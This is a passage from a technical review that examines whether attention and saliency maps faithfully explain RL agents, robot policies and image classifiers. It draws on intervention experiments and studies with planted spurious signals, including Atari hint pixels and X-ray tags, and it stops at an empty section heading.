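*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a long dispute. Jain and Wallace studied networks that process a text with a recurrent layer, give each word an attention weight, and compute the answer from the weighted sum. This design resembles the bottleneck in Mott's agent, so the dispute is relevant to agents, though not all of it applies to them.

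Jain and Wallace assume that an explanation should agree with other measures of importance. They compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, and usually found only a weak correlation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) did not contest this result in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. One likely cause is that a recurrent layer can spread information from one word to others, and a recurrent layer in an agent can do the same with cells of the screen. The assumption is less secure for agents, because the Pac-Man results show that the other measures disagree with each other.

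Jain and Wallace also assume that different attention weights should lead to a different output. When they shuffled the weights among the words, the answer often changed little, and they could usually find very different weights that gave almost the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a network learns the parameters that compute its weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights for one text no longer describes the same network. They instead trained complete networks to give nearly the same answers with weights as different as possible. This worked less well than changing the weights text by text, so the weights could vary less than Jain and Wallace had suggested.

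The objection is stronger for agents that make a hard selection. Tang's controller receives only the positions of ten patches, so selecting other patches changes everything it receives from the current frame. The action can stay the same only if the controller ignores the difference. In Mott's agent, different weights could produce similar sums, as in the text networks. Setting its small weights to zero did little harm, but that does not show what rearranging the large ones would do.

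Researchers also disagree about whether only one explanation can be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a second set of weights that produces the same output may be another explanation and does not refute the first. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe one possible basis for a decision, but someone looking for a spurious signal needs to know which of two sufficient inputs the agent actually uses.

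Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the network needs attention at all by setting all the attention weights to the same value. On some tasks the network did about as well as before, so those tasks cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything. The agents of Nikulin and colleagues allow a similar comparison, because when all the parameters of their module are zero, it multiplies every cell by the same number, ln 2, which leaves essentially the original network. In Breakout, agents with and without the module scored almost the same. The agent evidently does not need to single out parts of the screen to play Breakout well, so a bright region in that game is weak evidence that the agent depends on that region.

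Despite the dispute, attention maps are still of limited use in explaining agents that have a bottleneck, because the weights affect what reaches the later layers, regardless of what other weights might have done. Large transformers are closer to the case that worried Jain and Wallace, or worse, because information can take many routes. Zhang and colleagues found that the map may hardly change when one route is blocked.

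### Tests on robot policies and vision-language models

Removal tests show that attention maps of large models contain information about which inputs the models need, but how much depends on which layers a researcher uses. *GRAF-VLA* compares its gradient-weighted map with plain attention maps from the same robot policy, Evo-1. The policy ran whole tasks with some image patches removed, and the program chose which patches to remove each time the robot planned its next movements. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in two sets of simulated tasks.

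| Test | Random patches | Attention, early layers | Attention, all layers | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% removed | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% removed | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |

Attention from the early layers was clearly better than chance in every row. Averaging over all layers gave a less faithful map than the early layers did in every row, and in one case it was worse than keeping random patches. Many researchers average over all layers because it seems the neutral choice.

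The gradient-weighted map did best on Meta-World, and plain attention from the early layers did best on LIBERO. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient-weighted map, because its settings were tuned on the same kind of test, while the attention maps kept their published settings.

The ranking also depends on what the test measures. In another test on Meta-World, the policy acted on the full image, and the program only recorded how far its planned movements would have shifted with patches missing. Plain attention did slightly better at almost every level of removal. With the top 40% of patches removed, the shift was 19.03 for plain attention and 18.05 for the gradient-weighted map. A test of single actions can rank a map higher even if it is worse at finding what the task depends on, because a large shift may be harmless and a small one may make the gripper miss the object.

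*Embodied Interpretability* tests whether a map changes when the action does. It altered irrelevant parts of the image in 1,000 episodes of the robot policy π0.5 and correlated the change in each map with the change in the action. For three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention, and 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the paper's own perturbation score. The perturbation score had an advantage because it measures how much the action changes when parts of the image are blurred. Still, attention's correlations are moderate enough that the action can shift noticeably while the attention map stays much the same.

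The same paper also measured what share of the most important tenth of its perturbation map fell on irrelevant things, such as walls or reflections. Tasks with a higher share tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.77. This suggests that a map can help predict where a policy will fail. However, part of the correlation may come from mixing familiar and new tasks, and a tenth was the best of five cut-offs tried. Someone also has to decide beforehand which parts of the image are irrelevant.

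Blocking attention inside the model avoids altering the image, but it still puts the network into an unfamiliar state. *VLA-Trace* did this for π0.5. When the movement tokens could not attend to the image, success rates on four groups of tasks fell from 93.5–99.5% to 0–4%. When they could not attend to the instruction, success stayed at 96.5% or more on three groups and fell to 39% on the fourth. Attention to the image is therefore necessary, but the experiment does not test whether the brightest patches are the ones that matter.

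A sharp attention map does not mean that a model's answer is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models that answer questions about images in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. Across 3,090 cases, they found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct. Masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the models did use those patches.

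*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from 11 features of three such models' attention maps. The classifier was right only 52% to 55% of the time. A more complex classifier trained for a single model did better, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one in about 73% of pairs. The maps therefore contain some information about errors, but a person is unlikely to find it by judging whether a map looks focused.

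## Changing the environment to test what a highlight suggests

A removal test can show that a policy needs the highlighted pixels, but people usually infer more. When the gap in a Breakout wall is highlighted, they conclude that the agent is aiming at it. This is a claim about what the agent has learned, so it also predicts what the agent will do in new situations. Researchers can test it by creating one.

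### Many explanations, few experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims. Forty of the claims (87%) explain the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 (7%) come with further experimental evidence.

| Type of map | Claims | With an explanation | With further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |

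In two of the three tests, researchers changed what was on the screen. They suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent did not collect it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. In the third test, researchers who thought a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen only observed more games, in which it mostly died of suffocation.

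The nine claims about attention maps come from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues. One of them repeats the tunnel story. After an agent broke through the Breakout wall, its attention moved to the end of the tunnel. Nikulin and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent saw shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy, but they did not test this. The zero in the table slightly understates the testing by Mott and colleagues, who ran one experiment in which they added a fish to Seaquest, but none of the nine claims is about that fish.

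Some claims are too vague to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no observation could disprove this. A narrower claim, for example that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies, would be easy to check.

### A claim that can turn out to be false

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in the same form:

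{X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {R}, resulting in {B}

X is the set of bright things in the map, R is what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and B is its behaviour over many frames. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel.

The map is evidence only of which inputs the agent uses. A person has to propose what the agent has learned about them, and that proposal leads to predictions. For example, if an agent playing Breakout has learned to identify tunnels through the brick wall, a tunnel in another part of the wall should be highlighted too.

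The same form works for attention maps. In Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues saw two spots of attention, which they call trip wires, that stayed on either side of the agent's ship. When a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way. In this form, the claim is that the spots are salient, so the agent has learned to detect bullets there, which results in well-timed dodges. A researcher could test it by sending an equally dangerous bullet along a path that misses both spots. If the agent dodges just as well, the trip wires do not trigger the dodge. Mott and colleagues report no such test.

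### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game stores its current state, including the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and draws an image from it. Perturbation methods alter the finished image, which may then match no possible state of the game. Atrey and colleagues instead altered the state and let the game draw the image as usual. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set every part of the state.

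They distinguish three sorts of change:

- A distortion changes pixels but neither the state of the game nor anything a person would consider meaningful. Faint noise that fools a classifier is an example.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept under test, as when the whole board is reflected and the tunnel is still a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" change alters the state and unintentionally changes the concept as well, like a surgeon who cuts more than planned. Moving the player to a new place can do this.

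Whether a change to the environment is a good test depends on the claim being tested. Moving an enemy closer is the right way to study whether distance matters to the agent. It would be a mistake in a test of whether the agent uses the score display, because the agent might react to the danger instead of the score.

Atrey and colleagues trained one standard agent on Breakout and one on Amidar, for 40 million steps each. They made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of the same altered states, and measured an object's saliency as the average brightness of the map in a box around the object.

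### The Breakout tunnel

In addition to mirroring the wall, Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways by different amounts. This left the tunnel intact, so if the agent had learned to identify tunnels, the highlight on the tunnel should have been much the same in the new place. But it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right.

The paddle was on the right, so the highlight might have depended on how close the tunnel was to the paddle. To check, the researchers also moved the ball and the paddle to the far left, and the original pattern still did not return. The brightness in the original frame therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

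This result refutes the claim that the highlight reflects a general ability to identify tunnels. The agent might still aim at a tunnel in the usual place, or even at any tunnel, because Atrey and colleagues measured how the map changed and did not record where the agent sent the ball. They therefore tested the inference from the map more directly than the agent's aim.

### The Amidar score display

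In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps usually highlighted the player's figure, but the displayed score was often just as bright, which is odd because a player doesn't need the score to choose a path. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it might have memorised which action to take at which score, since the game runs the same way every time. They tested the claim that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board.

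Researchers changed the score display in four ways and ran the agent 50 times for up to 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the total reward, typically because the agent died early. However, the brightness of the highlight on the score display stayed very close to its usual pattern.

They then correlated the change in reward with the change in the display's saliency over the course of the game:

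| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the correlations for object maps is statistically significant, but by their figures three of the four are. This hardly changes the conclusion, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also come from the set-up. When an agent died early, they kept its last reward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which could make the two quantities change together.

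The experiment shows that a person cannot tell how the agent is using the score display just by looking at how brightly the map highlights it. When the score ran backwards, the agent played differently, but someone watching the map would have noticed almost no change.

For someone looking for a flaw, though, this is the most encouraging of the three case studies. The map marked something a sensible player would ignore, and changing it changed how the agent played. Huber and colleagues had found that a bright score display in Pac-Man may matter only for the value estimate, but in Amidar the display evidently affected the actions too. The intervention confirmed the suspicion raised by the highlight, but it did not settle which of the two explanations was correct.

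### The distance to enemies

Enemies in Amidar seemed to be highlighted when they came close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames and compared the distance of each of the five enemies from the player with that enemy's saliency. They then moved enemies closer and farther away and measured the saliency again.

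With object maps, the recorded frames showed no consistent relation, and the correlations after the researchers moved the enemies were all between −0.06 and 0.04. Atrey and colleagues report the same result for the other two methods, but their figures for perturbation maps do show a consistent relation in the recorded frames. All five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 and had no common direction.

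Distance does not seem to have caused the weak pattern in ordinary play. Enemies might, for example, come close more often in parts of the board where the map is bright anyway. Someone who only watched the agent could have drawn the wrong conclusion, even after carefully calculating correlations. The result refutes the claim that a bright enemy is one the agent has identified as close. It does not show how the agent avoids enemies, because the experiment again measured only the map.

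### Does the conclusion hold for attention maps?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" that can suggest what to investigate but cannot establish why an agent acts as it does. They tested two agents in two games and used no attention maps, so their results are not direct evidence about attention.

The criticism about blurring or covering parts of the frame does not apply to attention maps, because an attention layer computes its weights from the unaltered frame.

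The main criticism does apply to attention maps, because it concerns inferring a learned concept from a bright region. An attention map that marks the end of a tunnel leaves the same questions open as a perturbation map that does. In Ms. Pacman, Mott and colleagues found that perturbation maps of their attention agent matched its attention maps well. One attention head corresponded to the regions that affected the choice of action, and another to those that affected the value estimate. This match supports the attention maps, but it also suggests that they would have been no better at revealing whether the agent identifies tunnels.

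Two experiments with robots support the same conclusion, although both used large transformers without a designed bottleneck. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that steers a robot policy by modifying its internal state while it runs. For the same camera image, the attention maps from three late layers looked similar with and without the modification, and the share of attention on the task's objects stayed about the same. This resembles the result for the Amidar score, except that the intervention was inside the network instead of in the game.

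*VLA-Trace* covered parts of the camera image to see how robot policies performed without them. The policy π0.5 placed about 63% of its attention on the robot and the objects it was handling. Consistent with that map, hiding the target object lowered the success rate by 76 points on average. But hiding the background also lowered average success for every model tested, so the policies used the layout of the scene as well, even though the map highlighted it less. Covering the background also makes the image unfamiliar, which may account for part of the loss.

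"Exploratory, not explanatory" is therefore a reasonable rule for attention maps too, with one exception. The map in Tang's agent establishes what the controller received from the current frame, but not what the agent has learned to do with it.

### A fish added to Seaquest

Mott and colleagues tested whether their agent responds to what it attends to or has memorised the course of the game. In Seaquest, enemies appear at regular times and places, so an agent could do well by memorising when to shoot. The researchers added a fish to the image, coming from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training.

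The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it, fired and turned away. The fish was in the image but not in the game, so the shot could not destroy it. The agent then turned back and fired again.

This is good evidence against pure memorisation, since the agent cannot have learned a timetable that included this fish. The second shot is especially convincing because it depended on the fish still being there. The test does not fit neatly into Atrey and colleagues' three categories, because it changed the pixels and added a meaningful object but left the game's state unchanged.

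Mott and colleagues also say they wanted to show that attention influences the agent's actions and is not just correlated with them. The fish alone cannot show this, because it caused both the attention and the shot. They would have had to block attention to the fish and check whether the agent stopped firing. They report no comparison with an agent that lacks attention, which might have shot at the fish just as readily.

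### Altered racing and Doom scenes

Tang and colleagues ran a larger test of whether their agent could ignore changes that should not matter. Its controller receives only the positions of ten selected patches, and in the racing game most of these lie along the edges of the road. If the agent needs only these positions, changes elsewhere should not hurt its driving much.

In the racing game, they made three changes:

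- They shifted the colours of the road and the grass by a random amount, which stayed the same for the whole episode.
- They put black bars, each 75 pixels wide, on both sides of a window 1,000 pixels wide.
- They added a red blob that kept a fixed position relative to the car, placed so that it would cover little of the road.

They compared their agent with three others, without retraining any of them. The first, a world-model agent, learns to compress images into a short code from which it can reconstruct them, and a small controller then acts on that code. The second has the same structure, but a genetic algorithm trained all its parts together for the task. The third is a standard network trained with PPO. Each score is an average over 100 episodes.

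| Agent | Original | New colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention agent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| World model trained as a whole | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

With new colours, the attention agent lost 5% of its score and the world-model agent lost 27%. Tang and colleagues do not consider the 27% loss large, perhaps because the same agent did much worse in the other tests. The world-model agent's scores with new colours had a standard deviation of 353, so it probably drove well with some colours and failed with others.

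Tang and colleagues separately tested three changes to the Doom game: higher walls, a different floor texture, and a blue sign with text near the top of the screen. The attention agent scored 1,125 in the original game and 934, 1,120 and 1,035 respectively after the changes. The world-model agent scored 959 in the original game and below 250 after each change. Tang and colleagues suggest that a code designed to reconstruct the whole image has to include details irrelevant to the task, and that changes in those details then mislead the controller.

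These results fit the highlights, which suggest that the agent depends little on the rest of the scene. But the red blob hardly affected the PPO agent or the world model trained as a whole either, so an agent does not need an attention layer to ignore it. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their changes were "catered to attention-based methods". They did not alter the objects the agent attends to, and they expect that the agent might do as badly as the others, or worse, if those objects changed.

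### Where the racing agent failed

Tang and colleagues describe several harder tests that are more useful for judging what a highlight can reveal. In one, they added a second lane next to the real one. The selected patches moved to the new lane, and the car crossed over to drive in it. In ordinary scenes, patches along the road's edges would fit both an agent that stays on its own road and one that follows anything resembling a road, so separating these explanations requires a scene with two lanes.

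In another test, the researchers replaced the grass with online videos. When a cat appeared, the agent attended to the cat and the car stopped. The highlight immediately showed what had gone wrong, but only after the researchers had changed the scene.

An agent trained on the normal game failed when the background was random noise, scoring −58. Tang and colleagues then trained new agents in the noisy scene from the start. These agents managed to drive, with an average score of 577 for ten patches, but every patch they selected was on the noise rather than the road.

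In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) explain that the agent seems to work out where the road is from how many patches fall on the left and how many on the right, with the road being the area that has none. If so, the highlight is accurate, but a person would probably misread it. They would conclude that the agent ignores the road and relies on meaningless noise, when the agent is using the noise patches to find the road.

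The scores support this explanation, but only weakly, because they varied so much between episodes. The average rose from 452 with 5 patches to 577 with 10 and 660 with 20, which fits because more patches would trace the outline of the road more precisely. Tang and Ha inferred the strategy from the highlight, so it is the kind of claim that Atrey and colleagues want researchers to test. One test would be to cover part of the noise with a plain colour so that patches disappear from one side, and check whether the car steers towards the gap.

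### What an intervention adds and what it needs

The best interventions start from a prediction that could fail, and include a second change that should have no effect. Beylier and colleagues did this in Breakout. They made importance maps for agents trained with four algorithms and added up the importance of each object's pixels. The bricks received about 60% of the total in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, and about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. If these figures reflect what the agents use, changing the colour of the bricks should harm the DQN and QR-DQN agents more.

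They measured the harm as the relative change in reward,

Δr = (r_altered − r_original) / r_original

so −1 means that the agent lost everything and 0 means that nothing changed. With recoloured bricks, Δr came close to −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, Beylier and colleagues altered a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents. So the DQN agents did not fail merely because the image had changed.

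This result favours highlights more than those of Atrey and colleagues, probably because the claim was more modest. Beylier and colleagues predicted only which object mattered to which agents, and they averaged over 50 images instead of interpreting a single frame. They did not try to infer what the agents were aiming at. The maps came mainly from layer-wise relevance propagation, so the result still needs to be repeated with attention layers.

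Such tests require an environment that researchers can control. Toybox made this easy for two Atari games. In other games, Atrey and colleagues suggest editing the pixels to imitate a change in the game, which takes more work. They also warn that repeated changes are unsuitable for agents with memory, because the agent may carry the effects of one change over to the next. Mott's and Tang's agents both have memory, so a researcher would have to start a new episode for each change.

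The tests also take far more computation than an attention map. In Amidar, testing one suspicion about one agent with four changes to the score, and 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps for each change, takes up to 200,000 steps. A highlight that needs no extra computation can help by narrowing down what to test.

An intervention also needs a hypothesis about what to change. Atrey and colleagues changed the Amidar score because it was bright in the maps and looked out of place. If a spurious signal isn't highlighted, or is highlighted but looks reasonable, a person may never think to change it.

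## Planted spurious signals: what highlights and people detect

Researchers often plant a spurious signal to test whether highlights can reveal it. They add something to the training images that gives away the right answer, then confirm that the trained network relies on it. Next, they check whether the highlights mark the signal and whether people notice it. Because they know the network uses the signal, they can tell when a highlight misses it.

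### Hint pixels in Atari frames

Greydanus and colleagues ran such a test on agents. At the top of every frame, they added "hint pixels" that encoded a strong expert agent's most likely action. They then trained new agents, which they call overfit, to predict the expert's choices. These agents could learn to play the game or simply read the expert's likely action from the hint pixels. Greydanus and colleagues trained control agents the same way, but gave their hint pixels random values, which made the pixels useless.

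After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. The highlights, made by blurring one spot at a time, differed clearly between the two kinds in all three games.

The researchers then tested whether other people could tell an overfit agent from a control agent. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of both agents playing Breakout, first without highlights and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

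| Answer | Video alone | Video with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 68% named the ball after watching the plain video, and 68% named the hint pixels after watching the video with highlights.

By these percentages, 21 students named the hint pixels but only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three noticed what the overfit agent was using and still did not prefer the control agent.

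The size of the effect is uncertain because every student saw the plain videos first and no group watched the plain videos twice. Some students may have changed their answer because a second viewing made them suspect there was something to find. But students generally wrote that they had switched because the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots", so the highlights probably caused much of the change.

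Several things made this signal easy to find:

- The hint pixels were visible and separate from everything else on the screen.
- They have no role in Breakout, so a highlight on them has no innocent explanation.
- They were in every frame, so the students did not have to wait for the right moment.
- The students could compare the overfit agent with a clean one, and the question suggested that one of the two might be worse.

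Someone inspecting a real agent may have none of these advantages. They usually have only one agent, and the spurious signal may be rare, spread across the image, or part of an object that a sensible player would also use.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues made the task harder in several of these ways. They tested image classifiers, not agents, and all their highlights came from gradient methods. One classifier estimated a patient's age group from a hand X-ray, another graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and a third recognised ten dog breeds.

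In each case, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a background blur. In the hand X-rays, the signal marked children who had not reached puberty, one of five age groups.

To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that did not contain the signal c and that the classifier did not assign to the marked class j. They then added the signal and counted how often the classifier switched to that class:

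spurious score = P( f(x with c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class the classifier chooses for image x. A model counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and as "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. Adding the tag therefore makes a spurious model classify more than 85% of the other X-rays as pre-puberty.

Anyone who already suspects the tag can run this test without a highlight, and the result is easier to interpret. Highlights would be most valuable for finding signals that nobody suspects.

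### Three measures of a highlight

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the structural similarity index S, which is 1 for identical images. They consider values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Even two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. If E_spu(x) is the spurious model's map for image x and E_norm(x) is the normal model's, the three measures are:

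- Known signal: S(E_spu(x with signal), ideal map), where the ideal map marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern: S(E_spu(x without signal), E_norm(x without signal)). A high value is bad, because the spurious model then looks normal.
- False alarm: S(E_norm(x with signal), E_spu(x with signal)). A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks spurious.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (the average over noisy copies), guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

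| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

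When the tag was in the image, the spurious model's maps marked it reasonably well, with similar results for the stripes. The maps did not mark the blur, although it was in the image and the classifier relied on it. A blurred background covers a large area and has no sharp outline, so even a person who knew about it might not recognise it in a map.

The ideal map may be too strict a standard. The spurious score shows that the tag is enough to change the classifier's answer, but the classifier may also use the bones. In that case, a faithful map should mark both.

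### What a difference between two maps is worth

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that the maps do not reveal a tag the user does not know about, but its values do not directly support this. For three of the four methods, the values were between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers class as weak similarity. The two models' maps differed considerably for these methods, even for X-rays without a tag. Only guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both models.

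The conclusion may still be right, because a user could do little with this difference. Someone inspecting a classifier usually has no clean model to compare it with. They have only the map for a hand X-ray, which cannot highlight a tag because the X-ray contains none. They would have to notice that the map looks slightly wrong and then guess why.

Comparing against a clean model would not solve the problem either, because two clean classifiers trained from different random starting points may also produce different maps. The user would need to know how much difference is normal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, under methods that are "complete" and "linear", including Integrated Gradients, two models can have the same attribution scores for an image and respond very differently when the image changes, or have different scores and respond identically. A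 difference between maps therefore doesn't show that the models behave differently.

The cause-for-concern measure also combines two problems, because it assumes both that the user does not know about the signal and that the signal is missing from the images. A user who has not been told about a tag may still examine X-rays that contain it. The Oregon students were in this position, since every frame they saw contained the hint pixels. For such users, the known-signal values are more relevant, and they suggest that the map would mark the tag. These values do not show whether a person would notice the tag and understand what it means.

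An agent can rely on a marker that is always on the screen, like the hint pixels, or on one that appears only in certain situations and so may be missing from every frame a person checks.

### Two hundred people judge a classifier

Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to assess the dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

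Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: a SmoothGrad highlight, concept scores, or a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction. Concept scores measure how sensitive a class is to something the user defines with example images, such as floppy ears or a tag. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
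|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about the signal did not conclusively reject the spurious model, whichever explanation they were given. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale. Among participants who had been told, only those given concept scores rejected it.

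Highlights may still have raised some doubt about the spurious model, though not enough to stop a defective model from being used. Without a warning, people who saw highlights gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal model 4, whereas people who saw only predictions gave both models 4. A one-point difference between medians is weak evidence, because a difference of that size also appeared in the wrong direction, when people who had been warned but saw only predictions rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

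More surprisingly, the warning did not help people who saw highlights. They also gave the spurious model a median of 3. Concept scores may have worked better because they test a particular suspicion directly, while people have to interpret highlights.

Like other tests that need a hypothesis, concept scores can miss signals that researchers don't think to test for. In the computational tests, the scores detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those signals, but not the blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores did not differ significantly between the normal and spurious models.

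### People who learned to predict a biased classifier

Other experiments with image classifiers are more favourable to highlights. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people on three tasks. One used a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, highlights. They then predicted its answers for new photographs without highlights. Each person did this three times.

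| What participants studied | Correct, session 1 | Correct, session 2 | Correct, session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers and a decoy map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Answers and SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Answers and Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

The decoy map marked eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the classifier. It did not help, so the benefit of the real highlights came from what they showed about the classifier. Grad-CAM, which weights the activity of a late layer by gradients, helped most. SmoothGrad also helped, although it had not led people to reject the spurious dog-breed classifier.

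Differences between the tasks may explain this. The background is large and present in every photograph, and participants could look for a pattern across many examples. They also had to work out what the classifier was doing, whereas participants in Adebayo's study had to decide whether to recommend a classifier. A person can predict a classifier's answers from the snow without judging the classifier unfit for use.

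However, none of the six kinds of highlight improved people's predictions overall on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection, half of which the classifier had misclassified. Highlights seem to help most when a model relies on one simple feature that people can recognise and name.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the measures of Adebayo and colleagues because the values are hard to interpret without a baseline and cannot be compared between different kinds of explanation. To demonstrate this, they invented ideal highlights for a classifier that relied on a stripe and compared them with pure noise. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal highlights scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, so a score close to 1 can occur both when highlights clearly show the stripe and when they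 contain no information.

Cardozo and colleagues' alternative replaces the user with a second classifier, which takes a highlight and predicts whether the model that produced it was spurious or clean. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models from different random starting points. They trained the second classifier on the highlights of 70 models of each kind and tested it on those of the other 30 of each. The classifier therefore had to find differences larger than the normal variation between models.

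In theory, the second classifier's average error, measured in bits, is

error = 1 − D_JS + (a penalty for imperfect learning)

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the highlights of the spurious and clean models. It is 0 if both produce exactly the same range of maps and 1 if their maps never overlap. The penalty was usually too large to ignore, so the Explainer Divergence Score is the percentage of correct answers, with 50% expected from guessing.

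Cardozo and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on two sets of simple computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (objects in a room). The spurious signal they planted was a small square, a vertical stripe, or random noise covering the whole image.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
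| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The "unrelated" images did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class it marked. A person would see no sign of a problem in these images' highlights, yet the second classifier identified spurious models almost perfectly in 3dshapes. The highlights therefore contained information about the flaw that people could not see. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that researchers look for ways to extract it.

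This is a good reply to the claim that the maps contain no evidence of a spurious signal, but it does not show that highlights can reveal an unknown signal in practice. The second classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers labelled as spurious or clean, and the spurious ones all relied on the same signal as the spurious models in the test. Someone who had 70 models with the flaw to learn from would already know about it. A stronger test would train the second classifier on models that rely on stripes or squares, for example, and test it on models that rely on a signal absent from its training data.

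### Signals that a model has to use

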